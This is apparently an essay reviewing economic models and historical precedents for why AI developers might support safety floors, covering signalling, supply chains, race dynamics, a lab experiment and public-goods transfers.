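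An established company can gain from a rule even if the rule raises its own costs as much as a newcomer's. In another of Denicolò's examples, a newcomer has to pay 0.1 to enter the market and would then earn 0.111. If the rule adds 1/8 to everyone's unit costs, the newcomer would earn only 0.085, which is less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. The established firm keeps its monopoly and earns 0.191 instead of 0.111. An AI developer with a large business could therefore favour a floor without being any better at safety than the start-ups the floor keeps out.

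### Spending more than the law requires in order to change the law

Denicolò is mainly interested in how the leader gets its rule. In his model, the government wants what is best for society but doesn't know what the cleaner technology costs, while both firms do. The leader can adopt the technology before any law requires it. Economists call such voluntary effort overcompliance, and here it signals to the government that compliance is cheap. The government then revises its estimate of the cost and decides whether to make both firms adopt the technology.

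The signal works only under four conditions. First, the leader has to gain from the rule whether the technology is cheap or expensive. If it gained only when the technology was cheap, it could ask for the rule and the government could believe the request, as in Farrell and Rabin's account of informative cheap talk. Second, the rule has to be good for society when the technology is cheap and bad when it is expensive, or the government would have no use for the information. Third, the government has to start out so pessimistic about the technology's cost that it would not regulate without further evidence. Fourth, the leader has to care enough about its profits after the rule to accept lower profits before it.

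What the government learns depends on how much the leader cares about later profits. If the leader cares little, it never adopts the technology early and the government learns nothing. If it cares somewhat more, it adopts early only when the technology is cheap, and the government rightly regulates when it sees early adoption. If later profits matter a great deal, the leader is tempted to bluff by adopting early even when the technology is expensive. In the example with θ at 1/8, bluffing costs the leader 0.049 at first, and the rule would then bring it an extra 0.030 per period, so bluffing is profitable if the time under the rule counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the time before.

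Suppose the government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is cheap and would regulate if it thought the chance was above 50 per cent. A leader for which the technology is expensive then bluffs a quarter of the time. In a hundred such industries, twenty leaders would adopt early because the technology is cheap and twenty as a bluff, so a government that sees early adoption is undecided about whether to regulate. It regulates some of the time, and half of the rules it makes do more harm than good. Denicolò calls this "over-overcompliance". In another possible outcome, nobody adopts early and the government never regulates, but he considers this less plausible.

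An AI developer that commissions outside tests before any law requires them might be sending the same message. But the regulator would have to consider that the developer may be able to afford tests whose benefit to society doesn't justify their cost, and that it may gain if others have to buy them. In Denicolò's model, the rival can do nothing about this because the government expects it to say compliance is expensive whether or not it is. A regulator could check such a claim by having auditors examine what the same tests cost several developers.

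His account has different implications from two other explanations of why firms overcomply. If they do it to please customers, the public has to know about it, whereas a signal to the regulator can concern a production process that no customer sees. If they do it to prevent regulation, they would prefer that the law never pass, whereas a firm signalling that compliance is cheap wants the law and may lobby for it.

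Two American cases fit this last prediction. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California's air regulator to consider basing a new standard on it. Arco supported the regulations that followed, although the industry association strongly opposed them, and the industry became more concentrated afterwards. The chemical company DuPont belonged to an alliance of producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but broke with it in the mid-1980s and began to lobby for tighter rules. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained considerable market power when the rules came. Neither case proves that the early investment was meant as a signal. Both companies might have invested because they expected stricter rules anyway, and lobbied only once they had a product to sell.

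### Why a leader might keep quiet

A regulator's reaction can also discourage a leader from showing what it can do. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a 2016 chapter, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell explain why firms may be reluctant to signal that they are green. A firm that cleans up voluntarily reveals that it can do so cheaply, and a regulator with discretion may then demand more of it than of a firm that has not revealed its costs.

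The same early test could therefore help a leader or hurt it, depending on whom the regulator asks to do more. Suppose a developer shows that it can easily afford a month of outside testing, and the regulator responds by requiring two months. If the requirement applies to every developer, a rival with more faults to repair pays more to comply, as in Denicolò's model. If the regulator negotiates with each developer separately and requires two months only from the one that volunteered, the leader is penalised for its openness and the rival faces no new requirement. A leader that expects separate negotiations would do better to test in private or not at all. This gives it one reason to favour a *uniform* floor, under which it could show its abilities without being singled out.

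In earlier work, Lyon and Maxwell studied firms that take voluntary measures to head off a stricter law. The public doesn't necessarily benefit, because it may end up with a weak voluntary measure in place of a strong legal one. An AI developer that publishes a safety framework might want to show legislators that a law is easy to comply with, or that it is unnecessary. An observer can't tell which from the framework alone, but might be able to from the developer's lobbying on a particular bill.

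### When one company's accident costs everyone

A leader may also want a floor because an accident at a laggard can drive customers away from the whole industry and bring new rules. Researchers sometimes call this shared reputation a reputation commons because one firm can spoil it for the others, as one user can spoil a shared pasture.

Suppose an accident at a laggard would cost a leader 20 in lost sales and new restrictions, and that a laggard that buys one unit of safety cuts its chance of an accident from 10 to 4 per cent. The floor then saves the leader 1.2 in expected losses. But the leader also has to buy a fourth unit to stand out, which costs 1, so its net gain is 0.2. With four such laggards, the saving is 4.8 and the net gain is 3.8. The laggards still dislike the floor unless their own accident losses are large.

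This reason weakens if signalling works, because customers who can tell leaders from laggards may respond to a laggard's accident by switching to a leader, which then profits. Leaders depend most on a laggard's good behaviour when outsiders treat all developers alike. Even a developer with an excellent reputation among specialists could be in that position if legislators and the general public don't read safety reports.

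A leader's motive for supporting a floor also affects what it wants the floor to require. If it fears that a rival's accident would damage their shared reputation, it wants a requirement that prevents accidents and would be glad if rivals could meet it cheaply. It might even give them its testing tools. If it hopes to raise rivals' costs, it wants a requirement that is expensive for them, whether or not it prevents accidents, and would keep its tools to itself. The requirements a developer supports and whether it shares its tools are better evidence of its motive than a general statement in favour of regulation.

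### Who in the supply chain has to meet the floor

The analysis so far has assumed that each developer sells a finished product. When another company adapts a developer's model for its own customers, both can spend on safety, and a floor on one of them affects what the other does.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how this can go wrong. A general developer brings its model to a safety level β₀ at a cost of β₀². A specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². In the simplest case, the product's revenue equals its final safety level, β₁, and the two companies have agreed in advance how to divide it. If they split it equally, the developer stops at 0.25, the specialist takes the product to 0.5, and each nets 0.1875.

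Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.5. The developer can spend nothing on safety and leave all the work to the specialist, who still does slightly better by complying than by giving up. If revenue is still split equally, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. A floor of 0.38 would be worse, reducing safety by 24 per cent. If the companies instead bargain over the split after learning of the 0.49 floor, and choose the one that maximises their combined profit, the developer takes almost 88 per cent of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

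The paper proves that some weak floor on the specialist has this effect however the companies divide the revenue, provided neither takes all of it. But it also finds floors that both companies like. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, each nets 0.25 and the product is twice as safe as without a rule. The companies could not have relied on a promise to do the same, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would have done better to stop at 0.75, leaving the developer with only 0.125. The law makes the promise credible, and in principle both companies would pay for it.

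The same pattern appeared when the researchers added performance as a second quality and solved 49,686 versions of the game. Floors reduced safety when they were weak and applied mainly to the specialist, and helped both companies when they applied about equally to each. A general developer could therefore support regulating AI applications because this would shift safety work to its customers, or support regulating the whole chain because everyone would then do more. Legislators should check which companies the developer's preferred rule covers.

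*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, models a similar supply chain, but without the backfire. One provider sells several competing firms access to its AI model. The firms might be travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies then add their own safety training before competing for customers. Each extra piece of training data costs the same as the one before but prevents fewer accidents.

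Each agency therefore aims for a certain total, whoever supplies it. If that total is 100 units and the provider supplies 50, the agency adds 50. If the provider supplies only 30, the agency adds 70. A floor of 80 on the finished chatbot changes nothing, because the agency will reach 100 anyway, but a floor of 120 makes the agency do more. The provider never spends less in response to such a floor. It may spend more, because its work now saves the agencies more and it can recover part of that saving through its fees.

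Tsoy attributes the different result to the other paper's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The quadratic costs alone seem enough to explain it. With those costs and revenue that rises steadily with safety, the specialist adds the same amount, 0.25 in the equal-split case, to whatever the developer hands over, rather than aiming for a target total. Without a floor, a developer that neglects safety ends up with a less safe product and a smaller share of revenue, and a weak floor protects it from most of that loss. Travel agencies that always make up the shortfall already protect the provider, so a weak floor gives it no new reason to neglect safety.

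The better assumption may depend on the fault. A travel agency can probably train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice and test it until the agency is satisfied. A company that adapts a model with a hidden tendency to deceive may be unable to remove the fault at any reasonable cost, however safe it wants the product to be. Researchers could learn more by checking whether companies that adapt models do more safety work of their own when a provider does less.

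In Tsoy's model, a floor that forces the provider to spend more on safety reduces its profits, because it had already chosen the most profitable level of spending. A strict floor might drive it out of the market. But a moderate floor on the provider can increase the profits of the industry as a whole. The agencies that buy from the provider benefit from its safety work and would be willing as a group to pay for more of it, but separate fee negotiations don't lead to that extra spending. The agencies would then have more reason than the provider to lobby for the floor.

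The agencies may be spending more on safety than is good for them, because each wants lower accident costs than its competitors. Tsoy's formulas put their total spending about 41 per cent above the level that would maximise the industry's profit, assuming four agencies, services halfway between unrelated and identical, and avoidable accident costs that halve whenever the safety data doubles. As a group they would prefer a ceiling on that spending, as would the leaders competing for a contract.

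Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, treats all the agencies as identical and assumes perfect enforcement. According to an appendix, several competing providers would charge lower fees but spend the same on safety, as long as customers found it difficult to switch. Neither supply-chain model includes competition between a leading developer and a lagging one, so neither can show whether a leader would gain from burdening its rival.

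### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries have tried common standards after a disaster at one company threatened the rest of its industry. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the late 1980s the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

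In a 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants report to the US government and adjusting for each plant's size and products. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. This is what one would expect of a standard that is easy to join and hides differences between its members, since laggards gain most from being grouped with leaders.

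Heavier polluters might have improved slowly even without the programme, so the comparison has to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to do this statistically in a 2013 study of plants, covering 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants they studied was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

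The programme may nevertheless have protected its members' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 paper, Michael Barnett and King found that when one chemical company had an accident, investors also marked down uninvolved companies, but did so less after Responsible Care began. Members might have become better at preventing accidents even while their routine emissions increased. If they did not, investors were reassured by a standard that did little, and leaders benefited from a shared reputation without the safety that was supposed to support it. The association later required outside certification.

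American nuclear operators built a stricter system. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

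Joseph Rees describes how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book based on interviews and documents. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the government was also tightening supervision. Every operator joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The book is therefore better evidence of how the inspections put pressure on managers than of how many accidents they prevented.

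The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of that pressure. INPO criticised its management for years with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly criticised the owner's management to its board, and senior executives left. The owner made serious changes only after a regulator with legal powers had stepped in.

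INPO's members also had little to gain from each other's difficulties. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an operator could show a neighbour's engineers around its plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so a developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its systems would risk giving away the methods that make its models better.

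## Adding the race to the calculation

In the signalling calculations, a floor made it more expensive for leaders to stand out, so a leader needed some other reason to ask for one. A race can provide that reason, because each developer could take more care without falling behind if its rivals had to do the same. A floor might then benefit every developer, even one with no reputation to protect and no wish to burden its rivals.

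### A race in which caution costs position

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

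A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means that capability matters more and cutting corners on safety matters less.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

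*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 per cent. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five choose 0.4.

Suppose a law requires a safety level of at least 0.8 in the two-team race with full enmity. Each team would choose a lower level if allowed, so both choose exactly 0.8. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The only drawback of caution for these teams is falling behind in the race, and the floor holds both back equally, so they would welcome even a floor of 1. Real precautions also cost money, so real developers would prefer a floor somewhere below 1.

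If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. For example, if two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the other team could not overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. Under a floor of 0.8, the other team's score could be no higher than −0.2, so the front-runner could take every precaution and still win with a score of −0.1. Its chance of success would rise from 30 to 100 per cent. The runner-up would lose either way, so it would support the floor only if it placed some value on its rival's success.

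### Committing to caution in front of a rival

The teams in this model choose their safety levels simultaneously, but the same formulas can show what happens if one team commits to a level first. The table assumes two teams, no knowledge of capabilities, and μ and *e* both equal to 1.

| Case | Careful team's payoff | Rival's safety level | Rival's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
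| Both choose freely | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One commits to 0.8 and the rival doesn't know | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 43% |
| One commits to 0.8 and the rival knows | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 27% |
| A floor of 0.8 binds both | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% |

The careful team gives up part of its chance of winning if it makes the commitment without its rival knowing. When the rival knows, it can take more care too, because it is now likely to win and has more to lose from an accident, and this response makes the commitment worthwhile for the careful team. Visible safety spending can therefore benefit a developer even if no customer, official or recruit rewards it, provided that it changes a rival's behaviour.

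The rival benefits more than the team that made the commitment, though. It earns 0.42 when only the other team is bound, slightly more than the 0.40 it would earn under the floor. The rival would therefore prefer that the careful team remain the only one bound, while the careful team would much rather have the floor.

Askell and colleagues call this kind of situation a collective action problem: everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Suppose two developers earn 4 each if both are careful and 2 each if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. Each developer then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. If a regulator fines careless developers 1.5, a developer does better to be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If the fine is above 2, it does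 better to be careful whatever its rival does.

Askell and colleagues think five factors make cooperation easier: greater trust, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival and a larger loss when everyone is careless. They argue that companies should be willing to pay for arrangements such as self-regulation, up to the value of what they would gain from cooperating. Drug companies also benefit from being early but have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

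This argument holds only if arriving first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. The race may also have no finish line, in which case developers would be trying to stay ahead indefinitely. That could make cooperation easier, because a developer that cuts corners would have to face the same rivals again.

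### Why developers might race for something they would rather nobody built

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. If a developer has 100 units and a floor requires it to spend 30 on safety, it has at most 70 left for speed. The floor therefore slows the race as well as making each system safer. Without a floor, when the same total resources are divided among more developers, a larger share goes to speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and the system that wins is more likely to be catastrophic.

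The shared hazard can lead developers to race for a prize with a negative expected value. Suppose that every developer loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, and that a successful system is worth 20 to its builder and nothing to anyone else. If two developers race, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, so even the winner expects to lose 4. Before either knows who will win, each expects to lose 12. If one withdraws, the other continues at a safer pace and the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 per cent. The developer that withdrew expects to lose 15, so it would have done better to stay in, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

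In the paper's model, developers are in this position once their number exceeds a critical level, and below that level the prize is worth having. Askell and colleagues had already noted that a winner might consider its own system worse than no system, but still release it because a rival's system would be even worse for the winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related mechanism in a race to move first. When a developer compares moving now with waiting, the shared catastrophe cancels out because the developer would suffer it either way. In the example above, it cancels only partially because withdrawing lowers the risk by 5 points, but that reduction is too small to make withdrawal worthwhile.

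A credible commitment can help here too. UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026) reports that if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies calling for regulation may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Such a company would have a selfish reason to want its rivals regulated, even if it didn't hope to raise their costs more than its own.

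### When the computing power comes from customers

A safety floor slows a race only if the resources it requires would otherwise have gone into speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds serving customers as a third use of a developer's computing power. At the start, 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. A developer can therefore meet a higher safety requirement by serving fewer customers, without slowing its capability research.

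Gan follows three developers through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates each month and makes later models less dangerous, so a slower takeoff allows more of it to accumulate. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three would have earned. If they survive, each keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times that value. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

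The last column of the table shows what each developer can expect to earn under Gan's payoff formula, with the ordinary race set at 1. Safety research takes 5 per cent of computing power unless the table gives another figure.

| Case | Capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75.0% | 1 |
| They race with 25% on safety | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% | 1.9 |
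| Common research limit, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% | 2.1 |
| Best common research limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| One developer adopts that limit alone | 0.06%; rivals 35% | 69 months; rivals about 20 | 57% | 0.8; rivals 2.1 |

Requiring all three developers to spend 25 per cent on safety makes the race safer but also slightly faster. They move computing power from customers to capability research until customers have none and research has 75 per cent. Because safety knowledge grows faster, waiting another month prevents less harm, so they have less reason to hold back. If they also agreed on the best common research limit, the same safety share would bring the chance of catastrophe down to 4.1 per cent. Most of the drop from 53.6 per cent comes from limiting research.

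The developers stop serving customers so readily because Gan's formula gives customer revenue no value. A real developer needs that revenue to pay its staff and buy chips, so a safety requirement would probably reduce its research as well. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the opposite simplification by giving their developers nothing but research to cut. Regulators could find out which simplification is closer to the truth by checking what a developer cuts when it expands its safety work.

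Gan explains the speed of the race by asking how much danger a month's delay must prevent before a developer will accept it. Acting together, the three developers would wait another month if this lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the cost of receiving their earnings later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Ignoring the danger its speed creates for the other two adds 0.5 points to the requirement, and the reduced chance of winning the prize adds 7.5.

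The prize's effect on catastrophe risk depends on whether developers neglect the danger they create for others. If Gan removes the prize first, it looks far more important than the shared hazard, because 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit disappears. If he removes the neglect first, the prize accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference, because a developer that counted all the danger it created would need much more than the prize to race at full speed.

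### How far to trust the figures

Gan's inputs describe a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the importance of arriving early so that the model would produce that figure. The model therefore can't be evidence that developers race this hard.

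If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common limit lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller reduction. The prize then accounts for 44 per cent of the difference instead of 65, averaged over the two orders of removal. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value for the importance of arriving early will reproduce the assumed research share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although the questions were not specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

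The best common limit is also extreme, because a research share of 0.06 per cent nearly halts capability work. Takeoff ends within six years only because computing power in the model doubles every six months. The limit with a maximum delay of 12 months is easier to imagine as a policy, but it still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Neither calculation includes what the public would lose by waiting or gain from avoiding a catastrophe.

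### One developer's restraint

When one of Gan's developers adopts the best common limit alone, it achieves only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that would result if the limit applied to everyone. Its own expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If the developer instead makes a milder cut, reducing its research to 10 per cent, it loses little or nothing, because a better chance of survival roughly offsets its smaller chance of the prize. But the risk of catastrophe falls only to 68 per cent.

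Restraint doesn't always slow rivals, either. When one developer holds back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But they may also find it easier to take the prize from one another by speeding up. Gan shows that, for small changes, the first effect is stronger only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer keeps anyway, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. His main case has three developers and a prize worth exactly three times that value, so the two effects cancel and a small act of restraint brings no response.

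This may be why a commitment worked so well in the two-team example. Other things being equal, a developer is more likely to slow the race by its own example if it has one close competitor than if it has several.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit capability research, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still lead developers to do more or better safety work, but if they then raced faster, that would undo some of the benefit. The model leaves out how well the audits would work.

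### Whether rivals can see and respond

Gan argues that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not last, because each developer would gain by breaking it. But in his model, developers choose a research share once and cannot react if another cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, and finds that restraint can sometimes last without a government.

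In their model, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* as safety research and society's preparations advance. The firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and *g* is less than 1. If either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with the threshold and avoid the risk.

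The outcome depends on how dangerous the race is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), keeping pace cannot last, because either firm would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm slightly ahead would do better to slow down for a while. Between these values, either racing or keeping pace can last. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, each firm's profits are worth 0.40 if both keep pace with the threshold and 0.34 if both race.

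Even so, a firm can't get the better outcome by slowing down unless its rival does too. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up. If the rival then matches its slower pace, both stay safe, but if the rival races on, the firm has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up slightly worse off than if it had raced throughout.

Faster safety progress lowers both limits. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, they would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so the firms could sustain restraint at hazards that would previously have made them race. In the model, *g* is outside the firms' control, but the result suggests a benefit from publishing safety research that rivals can use. A developer that only wanted to look better than its rivals would have less reason to publish it.

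Restraint also depends on how soon each firm learns what the other is doing. Developers often use more advanced models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay before a rival can see new capabilities, and before those capabilities earn profits or create danger. A longer delay lets a firm that secretly races gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, restraint can survive a delay of up to 0.61 units of time under their formula. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest delay it can survive is 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but the tolerable delay is only about a seventh as long in the less dangerous race. If the hazard is above the upper limit, the firms can keep pace however long the delay.

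Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team race with μ and *e* equal to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. But those teams choose their safety levels only once, so a team can learn how close its rival is but can't respond later if the rival cheats. Publishing a ranking of developers' capabilities might so make them race harder, even though letting outsiders verify that each developer is keeping to an agreed pace could help them slow down.

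Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers would publish late and incompletely, and their findings would also help foreign rivals outside the arrangement.

### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in a race. The experiment paired 338 people, recruited online, as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and earned 1 if the rival also chose safe, or 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 if the rival chose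 safe, or 2 if the rival also chose unsafe.

After the fifth round, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100, or the players split it if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

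In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 each. But each would be tempted to choose unsafe just once, because a player who did so alone would win the whole prize and could expect about 99, even with the 90 per cent maximum. If both always chose unsafe under that maximum, each could expect only about 7.

The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people who disliked risk would choose the unsafe option less often. The data supported neither prediction, and people in every group often chose the unsafe option.

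Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this finding is less secure than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result only just reached statistical significance, and did not reach it when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were slightly higher for those who were ahead.

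The response to a rival's last move fits the idea that visible caution can slow a race and visible recklessness can speed it up. It doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both choices depended on earlier play. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also can't show how much more safely people behave without one. An unsafe player risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin everyone. The participants were ordinary internet users playing a short game, and the experiment didn't test a safety floor.

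A follow-up could test a safety floor by requiring some pairs to choose safe in at least a set number of rounds, and by making both players lose their earnings if there is a setback. It could also let one player make a binding promise before the first round, and compare pairs where the other player saw the promise with pairs where they didn't. Players could vote on the floor before and after taking the lead, which would show whether being ahead changes who wants it.

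### What a floor has to limit

A developer's commitment is most likely to slow its rivals when there are few of them, they can verify that the developer is keeping it, and they fear the shared hazard too. Otherwise the developer may just fall behind. Anthropic's pause in November limited speed directly, but outsiders could not easily verify it, and the company has several close competitors. Under these models, Anthropic is poorly placed to slow the others by example, although a short delay may not set it back much.

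The same reasoning applies to a rule that exempts a serious competitor. In the two-team race, a floor that applied to only one team would have the same effect as that team's own commitment, and the exempt team would gain the most. A national floor could give a foreign developer this advantage.

A floor must also limit whatever helps developers win the race. If developers can do more safety work only by slowing down, a minimum amount of safety work is enough. If they can divert resources from serving customers or raise more money, the rule has to restrict capability research itself, perhaps through a maximum share of computing power or a minimum time between training runs. In Gan's model, a safety floor could force capability research below its original 50 per cent only by requiring more than half of all computing power to go to safety. A direct limit on capability research could reduce it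 without prescribing how much safety work developers do.

Even a limit on research would not stop leading developers from spending on visible safety to impress customers. But it would make this competition less dangerous, because a developer could no longer respond to a rival's extra safety tests by using more computing power to move faster.

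## Comparing a floor with a transfer of resources

Unlike a floor, a transfer of resources leaves developers free to choose their own safety spending. If one developer gave computing power to another, the giver might cut its safety work by as much as the recipient expanded its own, leaving the total unchanged. Economists have worked out when this happens.

### When a transfer changes nothing

A public good is something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Peter Warr showed in 1983 that if two people both contribute voluntarily to a public good, moving income from one to the other doesn't change their combined contribution. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalized the result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) and worked out what happens when a larger transfer changes who contributes. Safety work that reduces a shared hazard is a public good for developers, but a test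 that only improves the reputation of the developer that pays for it is not.

A small example illustrates the result, though its numbers don't describe real companies. Two developers have 12 units of resources each. Each keeps some for its own use and spends the rest on reducing a danger they share. Its score is the amount it keeps multiplied by their combined safety spending. A developer that has *w*, gives *g* and expects the other to give *h* therefore scores

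(*w* − *g*)(*g* + *h*).

A developer does best when the two factors are equal, so each developer gives 4 and keeps 8. The total given is 8, and each developer scores 64.

If 2 units move from the first developer to the second, the first cuts its safety spending to 2 and the second raises its own to 6. Both still keep 8, total safety spending stays at 8 and both still score 64. Each developer keeps an amount equal to total safety spending, so that total is a third of their combined resources, however these are divided. An extra 3 units would raise both scores to 81, whichever developer received them. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of this research, shows that contributors with the same preferences always end up equally well off, even if their incomes differ.

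A floor of 6 does change the outcome. Total safety spending rises to 12, and each developer keeps 6 and scores 72. They could not reach this outcome by trusting each other, because if one spent 6 on safety, the other would do best by spending only 3, which would give it a score of 81.

### When one developer has stopped contributing

The result holds only if the transfer is smaller than what the giver was contributing. Suppose 5 units move instead of 2, so the developers have 7 and 17. The poorer one would have to contribute a negative amount to keep 8, so it contributes nothing, and the richer one contributes 8.5. The poorer developer scores 59.5 and the richer one 72.25. Any further transfer to the richer developer comes entirely out of what the poorer one keeps, and the richer one spends half of it on safety.

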